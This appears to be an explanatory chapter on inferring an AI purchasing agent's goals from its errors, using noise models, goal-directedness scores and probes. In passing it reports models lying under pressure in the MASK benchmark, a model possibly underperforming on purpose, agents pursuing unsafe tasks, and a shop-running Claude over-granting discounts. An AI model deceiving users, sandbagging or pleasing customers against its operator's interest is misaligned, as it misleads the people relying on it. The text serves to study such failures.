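The rationality parameter β says how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For two suppliers whose prices differ by Δ, the formula reduces to

P(dearer) / P(cheaper) = exp(−βΔ)

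Costly errors are therefore rarer. If an agent errs on 30% of orders at a $10 gap, its odds of an error are 3 to 7. Each further $10 multiplies those odds by 3/7, so the error rate falls to 15.5% at $20, 1.4% at $50 and 0.02% at $100.

One of several routes to this formula was the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice, in which adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged. The Boltzmann model has this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It can give odd results. If A and B charge the same price, the model gives each half the orders, but if A lists itself twice under different names, the model gives A two thirds.

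The economist Daniel McFadden's model of consumer choice, from 1972, starts from payoffs with random amounts added to them. Each option *i* has a payoff u_i plus noise τε_i, and the person picks whichever total is highest. Suppose the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve in which the chance of a value below *x* is exp(−exp(−x)). If option *i* happens to draw the noise value *e*, the chance that every other option falls short of it is

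Π_{j≠i} exp(−exp(−e) · exp((u_j − u_i)/τ))

Averaging this over all possible values of *e* gives 1 / Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/τ), which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/τ.

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended the idea to games, where payoffs depend on what the other player does. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses noisily, and each player's probabilities are the correct noisy reply to the other's. Economists write the rationality parameter as λ here. In Foster's matching-pennies game, Top earns Row kq − 1 more than Bottom if Column plays Left with probability q, and Left earns Column 1 − 2p more than Right if Row plays Top with probability p. The equilibrium solves two equations together:

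p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(kq − 1)))
q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

With Row's prize k at 8 and λ at 1, Row plays Top about 84% of the time, compared with 50% in exact equilibrium. Noise therefore explains why players favour their own large prize, but not why Foster's models chose Top in at least 95% of replies. If both players share one λ, no value of λ raises the rate above about 85%.

### One-word answers

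Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that a language model choosing a single token follows the Boltzmann model exactly. The rule that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities is the Boltzmann formula, with the scores as payoffs and the temperature as the scale of the noise. Halving the temperature doubles β. Raising it makes the choice noisier, which is why a higher temperature pushed immediate answers towards an even split in Foster's experiments.

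The proof does not show that the raw scores are related to payoffs. A model that scored suppliers by the length of their names would follow the formula just as exactly. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behave like preferences. They asked 12 models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer with one letter. Seven models had downloadable weights, so the researchers could read the raw scores directly. For the five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

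When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model was more likely to choose it. This is a weak test, because a model that chose the better option only 51% of the time would pass.

The models did worse when both options were the same investment. The two letters should then be equally likely, but nine of the 12 models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster swapped the two options to see when position affects real choices, and counted how often the seven downloadable models picked the same position both times.

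| Type of choice | Choices decided by position | Average strength of preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One option has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| The higher return comes with a higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| The options are about equal by the model's own fitted preferences | 42% | 1.8 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 6.1 means odds of about 450 to 1 and 1.8 means about 6 to 1. A favoured slot works roughly like a small bonus added to one option's score, which can decide a close choice but has little effect when the payoffs differ greatly. The purchasing agent shows the opposite pattern, since its errors lean towards A only when the price difference is large.

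The models also failed the test of irrelevant alternatives. When Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than the other two, the odds between the original two changed. The sampling rule keeps those odds fixed as long as the options' scores stay the same, so the change came from the scores, which shifted because a longer menu is a different prompt. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models ranged from 0.92 for a small Llama model to 0.12 for Gemma 4, about the value that a fifteenfold change in the odds would produce. An investigator who estimates β from two-supplier orders should not assume that it holds when a third supplier is added.

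### Why long reasoning is different

If a model reasons before it answers, its final choice depends on which line of reasoning *r* it happened to write:

P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) × P(answer | r)

Each token still follows the Boltzmann formula, but the agent's choice probabilities, averaged over many lines of reasoning, generally do not. Suppose the agent considers prices first in 90% of runs and delivery times first in the other 10%, and chooses based on whichever it considers first. If the more expensive supplier always delivers faster, the agent will pick it 10% of the time, whether the price gap is $10 or $100. The final token is almost certain in every run, so nearly all the randomness comes from the reasoning. Changing the temperature would change how often each line of reasoning appears, and nobody could calculate that effect from the final token's scores.

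Buchanan and Foster limit their result to one-token answers for this reason. They also asked four of the small models to explain their reasoning before answering, and the effect of position grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first slot's advantage rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds, and for Qwen3 8B an advantage of 0.31 became a disadvantage of 1.14. The models also responded more strongly to payoffs, but the ratio of the position effect to the payoff response still rose in all four, so a uniform increase in both effects cannot explain the result.

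Reasoning may still make choices more consistent in other ways. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites tests in which models that did more reasoning satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice more often. Either way, β only summarizes how a reasoning agent's choices vary with payoffs. The investigator has to estimate β from the log and check whether one value describes the whole log.

### Fitting the purchasing agent's errors

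The agent erred on 150 of the 500 small-gap orders, or 30%, which gives

β = ln(0.7/0.3) / 10 ≈ 0.085 per dollar

At a $100 gap, this value predicts an error rate of 0.02%, or about 0.1 errors in 500 orders. The agent made 50.

The investigator could instead choose the β that makes the whole log most probable. In this model, the expected loss at that β equals the actual loss of $6,500. The value is about 0.024, at which the model predicts 221 small-gap errors and 43 large-gap ones. The large-gap prediction is close to the actual count, but the small-gap prediction is more than six standard deviations above the 150 errors that occurred. No single β fits both counts.

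Lapses could make up the difference. If the agent ignores the prices on a fraction ℓ of orders and then picks either supplier with equal chance, its error rate is

ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ) / (1 + exp(βΔ))

With ℓ at 20% and β at 0.11, this model gives exactly 150 small-gap errors and 50 large-gap errors, but it gets the direction of the large-gap errors wrong. Inattention should favour A and B equally, yet 46 of the 50 favoured A. A split at least that lopsided would happen by chance in about one in two billion logs.

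The results at the small gap are evidence against the idea that the agent falls back on A whenever it is not paying attention. If it did, the same lapses would give A a net gain of about 42 orders there too. The actual gain was 6, about 3.6 standard deviations lower. The reruns are also evidence against lapses of either kind, because lapses occur at random and would not keep affecting the same 46 orders.

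A better candidate is a taste for supplier A, an amount *w* in dollars that the agent treats A as being worth on top of the price. The log-odds of choosing A are then

β(w − Δ) when A is dearer by Δ
β(w + Δ) when B is dearer by Δ

At the small gap, the agent chose A in 31.2% of orders when A was more expensive and in 71.2% when B was, so the log-odds of choosing A are −0.791 and 0.905. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 20β = 1.696, and adding them gives 2βw = 0.114, so β is about 0.085 and w is about $0.70. With only 500 orders, the true taste could plausibly be anywhere from −$1.60 to $2.90, so the agent may have no taste for A.

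At the large gap, the agent chose A in 18.4% and 98.4% of orders, with log-odds of −1.489 and 4.119. The same steps give a β of about 0.028 and a w of about $47, with a plausible range of $34 to $59.

The fitted model therefore describes a different agent in each half of the log. The table shows how many errors each fit predicts and the single pair of values that best fits all 1,000 orders.

| Price gap | Dearer supplier | Actual errors | Small-gap fit (β = 0.085, w = $0.70) | Large-gap fit (β = 0.028, w = $47) | Best single fit (β = 0.024, w = $12.50) |
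|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | A | 78 | 78 | 184 | 129 |
| $10 | B | 72 | 72 | 42 | 92 |
| $100 | A | 46 | under 0.1 | 46 | 27 |
| $100 | B | 4 | under 0.1 | 4 | 16 |

An agent that valued A at $47 would pay $10 extra for it on about 184 of the 250 small-gap orders where A was more expensive, but this agent did so on 78. The best single fit does not match any of the four counts. Its chi-square statistic is about 72, whereas the statistic for a correct model with two fitted numbers would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time. So no single combination of taste and noise level fits both halves.

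Part of the mismatch may come from measuring the gap in dollars. An agent might respond to percentages instead, and the orders with large gaps may just be large orders. For ordinary noise to produce a 10% error rate, the percentage gap would have to be about 2.6 times as big on the large-gap orders as on the small-gap ones, which would be true if the large-gap orders were worth about four times as much. The investigator should repeat the fit with percentages. The new fit could explain why the agent made 50 expensive errors, but it would still predict that about half of them favour B.

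The reruns suggest a better description. The fits above assume that all orders with the same price gap have the same chance of error, but the agent got 46 large-gap orders wrong in at least 27 of 30 runs and got most of the others right. If β is 0.085 throughout, choosing A that reliably at an extra cost of $100 requires a *w* of at least $126 on those orders:

w ≥ 100 + ln(0.9/0.1) / 0.085 ≈ 126

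On most other orders, *w* can be close to zero. The $47 figure is an average over two very different groups, so it is not accurate for either.

### A taste or a misperception

Calling *w* a taste suggests that the agent values supplier A, but the equations do not require this. Suppose the agent values giving A an order at *t* dollars and also underestimates A's price by *m* dollars. Its log-odds of choosing A when A is dearer are

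β(t + m − Δ)

We can infer only the sum t + m from the choices. An agent that has a strong preference and reads the quotes accurately behaves exactly like an agent that has no preference and misreads them.

In the euro example from the first section, A costs $100 more, but the agent underestimates A's price by $200. If β is 0.085, the agent's log-odds of choosing A are 0.085 × (200 − 100) = 8.5, so it buys from A in more than 99.9% of runs. If A quotes only some of its large orders in euros, *w* will be $200 on those orders and zero on the rest, and 46 such orders among 250 would produce the pattern in the log. An agent that valued sending each of those orders to A at $200 would produce the same pattern.

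For the six orders that moved to B in the swap test, *w* applied to whichever option was listed first, rather than to A itself. For the other 40, we still cannot distinguish *t* from *m* using the choices.

Better statistics on the same log would not separate *t* from *m*. The investigator has to change one without changing the other, for example by converting every quote to dollars before the agent sees it. Andrews makes a related point about tests of whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. These tests can establish that some objective would explain the choices, but they do not restrict which objective it is, so it could be a terrible one.

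### What the rationality parameter depends on

The purchasing agent's β is 0.085 per dollar. If the investigator recorded prices in cents, β would be 0.00085, but the agent would be no less rational. To compare β across tasks, one can multiply it by a typical difference in payoff in each task. Here, a $10 difference gives 0.85.

Temperature also affects β. For one-token answers, β combines how strongly the model's raw scores respond to payoffs with how much noise the sampling adds. Buchanan and Foster could separate the two for models with downloadable weights. At the same temperature, one extra unit of payoff moved Gemma 4's scores almost 40 times as much as the small Llama model's. An investigator who saw only the choices and didn't know the temperature could not tell an agent that barely responds to price from one whose operator has turned up the randomness.

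Wording can change a fitted preference even more. Buchanan and Foster gave the small Llama model the same investments in three wordings, and the estimate of its risk aversion ranged from 0.00015 to 0.0091, a factor of 60. The method can work well, though. When they trained the same model to have a risk aversion of 0.0045, they recovered 0.00456 from choices that were not in the training data. An estimate from a model without this training may therefore be precise and still reflect the prompt's wording as much as the model's attitude to risk.

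Pechon-Elkins and Chun had a more basic problem when they fitted λ to their games, because some of the payoffs they used were wrong. Their formula for the bluffing game gave players the number they claimed, plus 2 for a successful bluff, which the real game does not do. Among the five models with usable data, the fitted λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini bluffed on only 11% of its low numbers, the furthest of the five from the equilibrium rate of two thirds, so its high λ does not show that it was the most rational.

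In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fitted λ was zero for every model with usable data. A λ of zero means random choice, but these models cooperated in 85% to 99.5% of their rounds. The payoff formula mostly favoured defection, and λ cannot go below zero, so random choice was the closest fit for players who steadily did the opposite of what the formula favoured. A low λ can therefore mean that the agent is noisy or that the investigator is wrong about what it is maximising. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now treat λ only as a summary of the fit and no longer compare it with values for people.

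They also tested whether quantal response predicts anything a simpler description would miss. They fitted several models to 70% of the games and scored them on the rest by average log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better, and a coin flip scores −0.693.

| Model | Quantal response | One fixed bluffing rate |
|---|---|---|
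| GPT-4o-mini | −0.693 | −0.363 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.693 | −0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.680 | −0.608 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.693 | −0.620 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.691 | −0.650 |

For all five models, quantal response fit the bluffing worse than a constant bluffing rate for each model, and it was hardly better than a coin flip. The incorrect payoffs may be part of the reason, but exact equilibrium play under the correct payoffs did not explain when the models bluffed either. Claude Haiku bluffed on 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, although an equilibrium player never bluffs with a 3.

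In the same kind of comparison on the purchasing log, a fixed error rate of 20% scores −0.500 per order and the best β alone scores −0.490. Taking the price gap into account therefore barely improves the noise model's score, even though the agent's error rate falls from 30% to 10% as the gap grows. Adding lapses raises the score to −0.468, but giving each of the four groups its own error rate raises it to −0.445, mostly because this captures the agent's tilt towards A.

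These failures are possible only because the Boltzmann formula restricts the form of the noise. In 2008 the economists Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that quantal response rules out very little without such a restriction, a result that Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge. Suppose random noise makes A seem $110 better than it is in 90% of runs and $990 worse in the other 10%. The noise averages zero, since 0.9 × 110 = 0.1 × 990, yet the agent would choose A in 90% of runs even when A costs $100 more. By adjusting the noise, an investigator could explain any error rate at any price gap without mentioning a goal. A claim that noise explains an agent's behaviour therefore means little unless the investigator fixes the form of the noise before looking at the errors.

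### When the errors are systematic

Treating an agent's systematic errors as noise can lead to wrong conclusions about its goals. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known goals and biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, and had an observer try to infer the goals from the behaviour. When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

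In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. An observer who assumes that mistakes are random noise reasons that nobody would make such a large one by chance, and concludes that the person values the small reward almost as much as the large one. Similarly, an investigator who sees the purchasing agent overpay by $100 and infers that it has a preference for A worth $47 may be mistaking a misread currency for a preference.

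Chan and colleagues found that the observer often did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. An investigator who suspects that the purchasing agent is mixing up currencies could therefore test the idea without knowing the exact exchange rate on each order. They also found that some biased behaviour reveals more about a person's goals than perfect behaviour does, provided the observer models it correctly. This is why small-gap errors are useful. A flawless agent with a $5 taste for A would choose the cheaper supplier every time, so its choices would not reveal that taste, while a noisy one would make more errors in A's favour than in B's.

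The noise model can still be useful when errors are systematic. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) first estimated β by watching simulated and real people pursue a known goal. This helped them infer unknown goals later, even when the people had systematic biases. The result is compatible with that of Chan and colleagues, who fixed β in advance. A biased person's choices look noisy, so the fitted β is low and the observer draws weaker conclusions from each mistake.

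Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low. They prove that once a person makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to their true goal falls exponentially as β rises. With β at 0.085, an agent that cares only about money would choose a supplier charging $100 more about once in 4,800 orders, so one such purchase would look like strong evidence of another goal. With β at 0.022, the value that matches the large-gap error rate, it would do so once in ten orders. An investigator who is unsure about β should therefore try several values and be suspicious of any hidden goal that appears only at the high ones.

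A lower β still treats each error as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose a version that learns from repetition. They apply the formula to policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected payoff of the policy)

Their example is a commuter who takes a slower route to work four days in a row. If the ordinary model already includes the commuter's goal of arriving quickly, these trips don't change it, and it still predicts the fastest route on the fifth day. The policy version also favours the fastest route at first, but each slower trip raises the probability it assigns to the commuter having a rule of taking the slower route.

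How quickly the prediction changes depends on the model's prior for how consistent people are. Laidlaw and Dragan's main setting assumes considerable consistency. If there are two options and payoffs are ignored, someone who has taken an option once will take it again with probability (0.2 + 1)/(0.4 + 1), or 86%. This probability is lower if the option has a lower payoff than the other, and it rises again with further repetitions.

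They tested both versions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy version predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other players, although its only recorded play came from the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

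After a few reruns, the policy version would predict that the purchasing agent gives certain orders to A almost every time, and would still predict the cheaper supplier for the others. Its predictions would be the same whether the agent was misreading A's quotes or steering business to A.

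## Testing whether the agent was able to do better

On 40 orders, the purchasing agent still overpays supplier A by $100, whichever supplier comes first on the page. The investigator should now find out whether the agent could have got these orders right.

An agent that lacks a skill lacks it on every run, so its errors recur. They also tend to go in one direction. An agent that reads euros as dollars, for example, favours whoever quotes in euros.

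The investigator can work out in advance which orders such a gap would affect. At $1.20 to the euro, the agent divides the true price of a euro quote by 1.2. Suppose supplier B charges P dollars and A, quoting in euros, charges $100 more. The agent picks A if

(P + 100) / 1.2 < P

which is true whenever P is above $500. The agent would therefore overpay on orders above that size and get smaller ones right. An agent willing to pay A up to 20% extra would have the same cut-off, but it would also overpay A on quotes in dollars.

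### Comparing the whole task with its parts

The main test of ability is to measure each component skill separately, predict what the agent could achieve with those skills, and compare the prediction with what it did. Everitt and colleagues turned this comparison into a number, which they call goal-directedness:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

Each R is an average score. R_actual is the agent's own, R_random comes from choosing actions at random, and R_able is the best an agent with the same relevant skills could achieve. A GD of 1 means the agent made full use of its skills, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its skills.

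In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The researchers separately tested the component skill, which was estimating the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers. For each one, they took the real heights, added errors drawn from the model's results on that test, and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was R_able.

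The following numbers are invented. Four blocks are 10, 9, 7 and 6 cm high. The six possible two-block towers average 16 cm, so R_random is 16. In the simulation, which includes the model's measuring errors, it picks the best pair (19 cm) 80% of the time and the second best (17 cm) otherwise, so R_able is 18.6. The towers the model actually builds average 17.3 cm.

GD = (17.3 − 16) / (18.6 − 16) = 1.3 / 2.6 = 0.5

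The real towers are 1.7 cm shorter than the best one. The model's limited measuring skill accounts for 0.4 cm of the difference, and the other 1.3 cm comes from its not using the skill it has.

In the other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height. Depending on the task, it also had to measure the blocks first or carry out the building moves, some of which the software changed at random. The component skills included thinking of possible arrangements, working out the tower heights in each and picking the best arrangement.

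Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were consistent with full use, a score of 1. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, which is taller than any block could be. It noted that it should probably measure again, then wrote, "However, for now, I'll proceed". A 9 cm block will look shorter than an 8 cm block about 20% of the time with one reading each, but less than 1% of the time with nine readings each.

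GD can differ sharply from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was all they had to do, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the tower, which lowered their GD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but had a very high GD, because they performed roughly as well as their component skills predicted.

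Long conversations can make models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues considered whether this explained the shortfall. They led the Gemini models through the component tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also helped, but its towers still fell well short of the prediction.

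A harder objection is that combining skills is itself a skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that agents often fail the whole task even when they get most individual steps right. This is partly because small risks of error add up over many steps. A good simulation includes that effect but cannot account for a skill that nobody measured. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the whole task, though on some tasks they had needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

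A low GD therefore means that limits in the measured skills don't fully explain the agent's performance, but it doesn't identify the other causes. The agent may have been saving effort or pursuing a goal other than the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring carefully. A model may also underperform on purpose, as OpenAI's o3 may have done in one disputed case, so failing a component test does not prove that a model lacks the skill.

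The scores are out of date. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these were hard to evaluate because they often made up the environment's replies. Evidence from newer models is less direct, but Kelly and colleagues found uneven results on closely related prompts, which also suggests that models have abilities they do not reliably use.

### Moves that make sense on a mistaken map

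An agent can use its skills fully and still choose badly because it is wrong about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for such mistakes inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, navigate to a goal square on a grid with walls. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model chose one step at a time. A standard search program worked out the best steps for comparison.

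The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the mistakes did not come from a quirk of the layout.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small program that uses the numbers inside the model to predict whether each square was a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. It was right about 70% of the time. Maps built from its predictions placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their real positions but were vague about walls. The researchers worked out the best step on each map and checked whether the model's wrong steps would have been correct on that map.

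| Wall density | Steps that were right on the real grid | Steps that were right on the decoded map | Share of wrong steps that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (a maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong steps made sense on the decoded map. Someone who saw only the model's route might have concluded that it was not really trying to reach the goal, even though it was often heading sensibly for where the goal seemed to be.

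Some of these matches will be luck. If only one of four directions is best, even an unrelated map would justify about one wrong step in four. The real grid also predicted the model's steps better than the decoded map did (86.9% on average, compared with 82.5%), so the decoded map is an imperfect copy of whatever the model relied on. In early experiments, Arghal and colleagues changed the model's internal state, but its steps changed only when they altered every layer at once. The probe therefore shows that the model contains information about the map, but it does not establish that the model used the decoded map to choose its steps.

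One deviation had little to do with ability. On grids where the model had to fetch a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers made the task easier by removing the door but leaving the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps went towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

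### Asking for the agent's belief under neutral conditions

An investigator who cannot see inside a model can ask it what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this to distinguish lying from being wrong. They asked each model a factual question three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no facts they added two related questions as a consistency check. They counted consistent answers as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, they put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for a client.

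A model was wrong if its belief was false, and it lied if its statement under pressure contradicted its belief. A model without a consistent belief could not count as lying. Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that counted only false statements would not have distinguished dishonesty from inaccuracy. As a check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier statements. Its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time.

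Newer models have done better. On Scale AI's *MASK*, a public ranking last updated in September 2025, honesty scores ranged from about 43 to 96 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95. Evasive answers and cases where the model had no belief count as not lying in these scores, and together they made up roughly 25% to 35% of responses.

Comparing a model's answer under pressure with its neutral answer is useful even if people disagree about whether a model can intend to deceive. Alignment researchers at Anthropic included MASK scenarios in a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They point out that something has gone wrong if the model contradicts its neutral answer under pressure, whether one calls this lying or inconsistency.

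For a purchasing agent, the neutral question is which supplier is cheaper, asked several times in fresh conversations with nothing to buy.

| Neutral answer | Choice when buying | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently A, which is wrong | A | The agent lacks the knowledge or skill to compare the quotes |
| Consistently B, which is right | A | The agent did not use what it could work out, or wanted something else |
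| Changes from run to run | Either | The agent has no settled belief about the prices |

We can't tell from a contradiction alone what caused it. Some of the MASK prompts ask directly for a false statement, so a model that lies in response may just be obeying its user. A neutral question can also lead an agent to do work that it skipped during the task. For example, the models that Everitt and colleagues tested measured blocks more carefully when they were asked only about height. So a correct answer to a neutral question shows that the agent could have known which supplier was cheaper, but it may not have known when it bought.

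### Supplying what is missing

The investigator can also give the agent the fact or tool it seems to lack and see whether the deviation disappears. Making one change at a time helps. If an agent ignores a delivery fee, the investigator might first check that the fee appears in the prompt. If it appears many pages before the decision, repeating it just before the agent chooses would test whether the agent had lost track of it. If the agent still ignores the fee, giving it a calculator would test whether it has trouble adding.

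If helping an agent with one skill does not improve its results, that is only weak evidence against limited ability, because the agent may lack other skills too. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gave three small models human-written plans for tasks on websites. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%, so poor planning could not have been the only problem. The models also had trouble carrying out the plans, and 41.2% of Gemini's actions were redundant.

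An improvement in the agent's choices can also mislead the investigator. If the investigator adds a line saying "B is cheaper by $100", the agent gets the correct comparison but also a hint that price matters. A fairer test would put every quote in the same format and add no comment. The investigator should also apply the change to orders that do not have the suspected problem. If the agent's errors on those orders disappear too, it was probably responding to the hint or the new format.

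### Abilities and propensities

An able and well-informed agent may still do badly because of a tendency, such as being too cautious. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. More capability always helps or at least does no harm, but a propensity can hurt performance if it is too strong or too weak.

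Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, expressed this difference mathematically. They started from a standard model of test results, in which a system with ability θ faces a question of difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The number *a* controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For a propensity, θ is the strength of the tendency, and each question has an ideal band from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*:

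P(success) = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)) / σ(a(u − l)/2)²

The first factor is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when the tendency is too strong. The denominator makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the one for abilities.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle option is best. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. The researchers give this question a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. When *a* is 1.65, an agent at −1, the middle of the band, always succeeds. An agent at either limit succeeds about 54% of the time, and an agent two points outside the band succeeds about 4% of the time.

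How strong a preference must be to change an agent's choice depends on how much money the agent would give up. Suppose an agent likes red and has to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. Even a slight preference for red would lead it to take the red pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would. An investigator can therefore estimate the strength of the preference from the difference in money at which the agent starts to choose the blue pot, as long as the agent can read the amounts.

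Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions easy enough that a lack of ability should hardly affect the answers. The questions measured preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to answer without knowing. The researchers used prompts to push 12 models towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. The correlation was weaker for some models, and was only 0.12 for a Nemotron model's introversion.

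Knowing about propensities only slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. The researchers trained a program to make these predictions from ratings of the abilities each question required, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding ratings for propensities raised the score by 0.019 on benchmarks the program had not seen in training, and made no significant difference on benchmarks it had seen. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but have not tested this.

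The ideal bands are also hard to determine. Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities. They had one language model write questions with a specified band and another estimate each question's band without seeing the specified one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. An investigator should therefore treat a small measured propensity with caution.

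An agent can also be too inclined to pursue its assigned task. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave computer-operating agents tasks they should have questioned or abandoned, such as unsafe or impossible ones. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%. A high GD on block towers is a good sign, but an operator would not want an agent to pursue every instruction as single-mindedly.

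### A real shop run by a model

It can be hard to tell whether an agent did poorly because it lacked tools or because of a propensity. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic opened a shop in its San Francisco office and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 choose the stock, set prices and deal with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. The shop lost money.

Some losses seemed to come from a lack of information or care. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Other losses came from generosity. Customers talked the agent into many discounts, and it gave some items away. An employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent accepted the point and announced a plan to end discount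 codes, but it was offering them again within days. Giving the agent the argument it had missed therefore did not stop the discounts, though it may also have lost track of its plan, since Anthropic reports that memory was a substantial difficulty.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company gave the agent better tools. It could now always see what it had paid for an item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

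The improvement suggests, but does not prove, that missing tools and procedures had caused much of the loss. Anthropic had also replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts, and the employees were growing tired of asking for discounts. To separate these causes, the company would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

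The agent's willingness to please was harder to remove. Anthropic added a second agent, running on the same underlying model, to manage it. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. We would expect this if the agent had a steady tendency to please customers and did so in other ways when discounts became harder to give. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". It did not test this by changing the training.

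One mistake in the second phase came more clearly from a gap in knowledge. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. When another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, the manager cancelled the plan.

### Converting the purchasing agent's quotes

For the 40 remaining orders, the investigator first tests separately the skills the task requires. In fresh conversations with nothing to buy, the agent receives pairs of totals in dollars and always picks the lower one. It then receives the original quotes and has to state each total in dollars. On 15 orders, it gets both totals right every time. On the other 25, supplier A quotes in euros, and the agent reports the euro figure as dollars.

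An agent that fully used these skills would still overpay on the 25 orders with euro quotes, but it would get the other 15 right. The purchasing agent overpays on all 40, so the currency mistake can explain only some of its errors.

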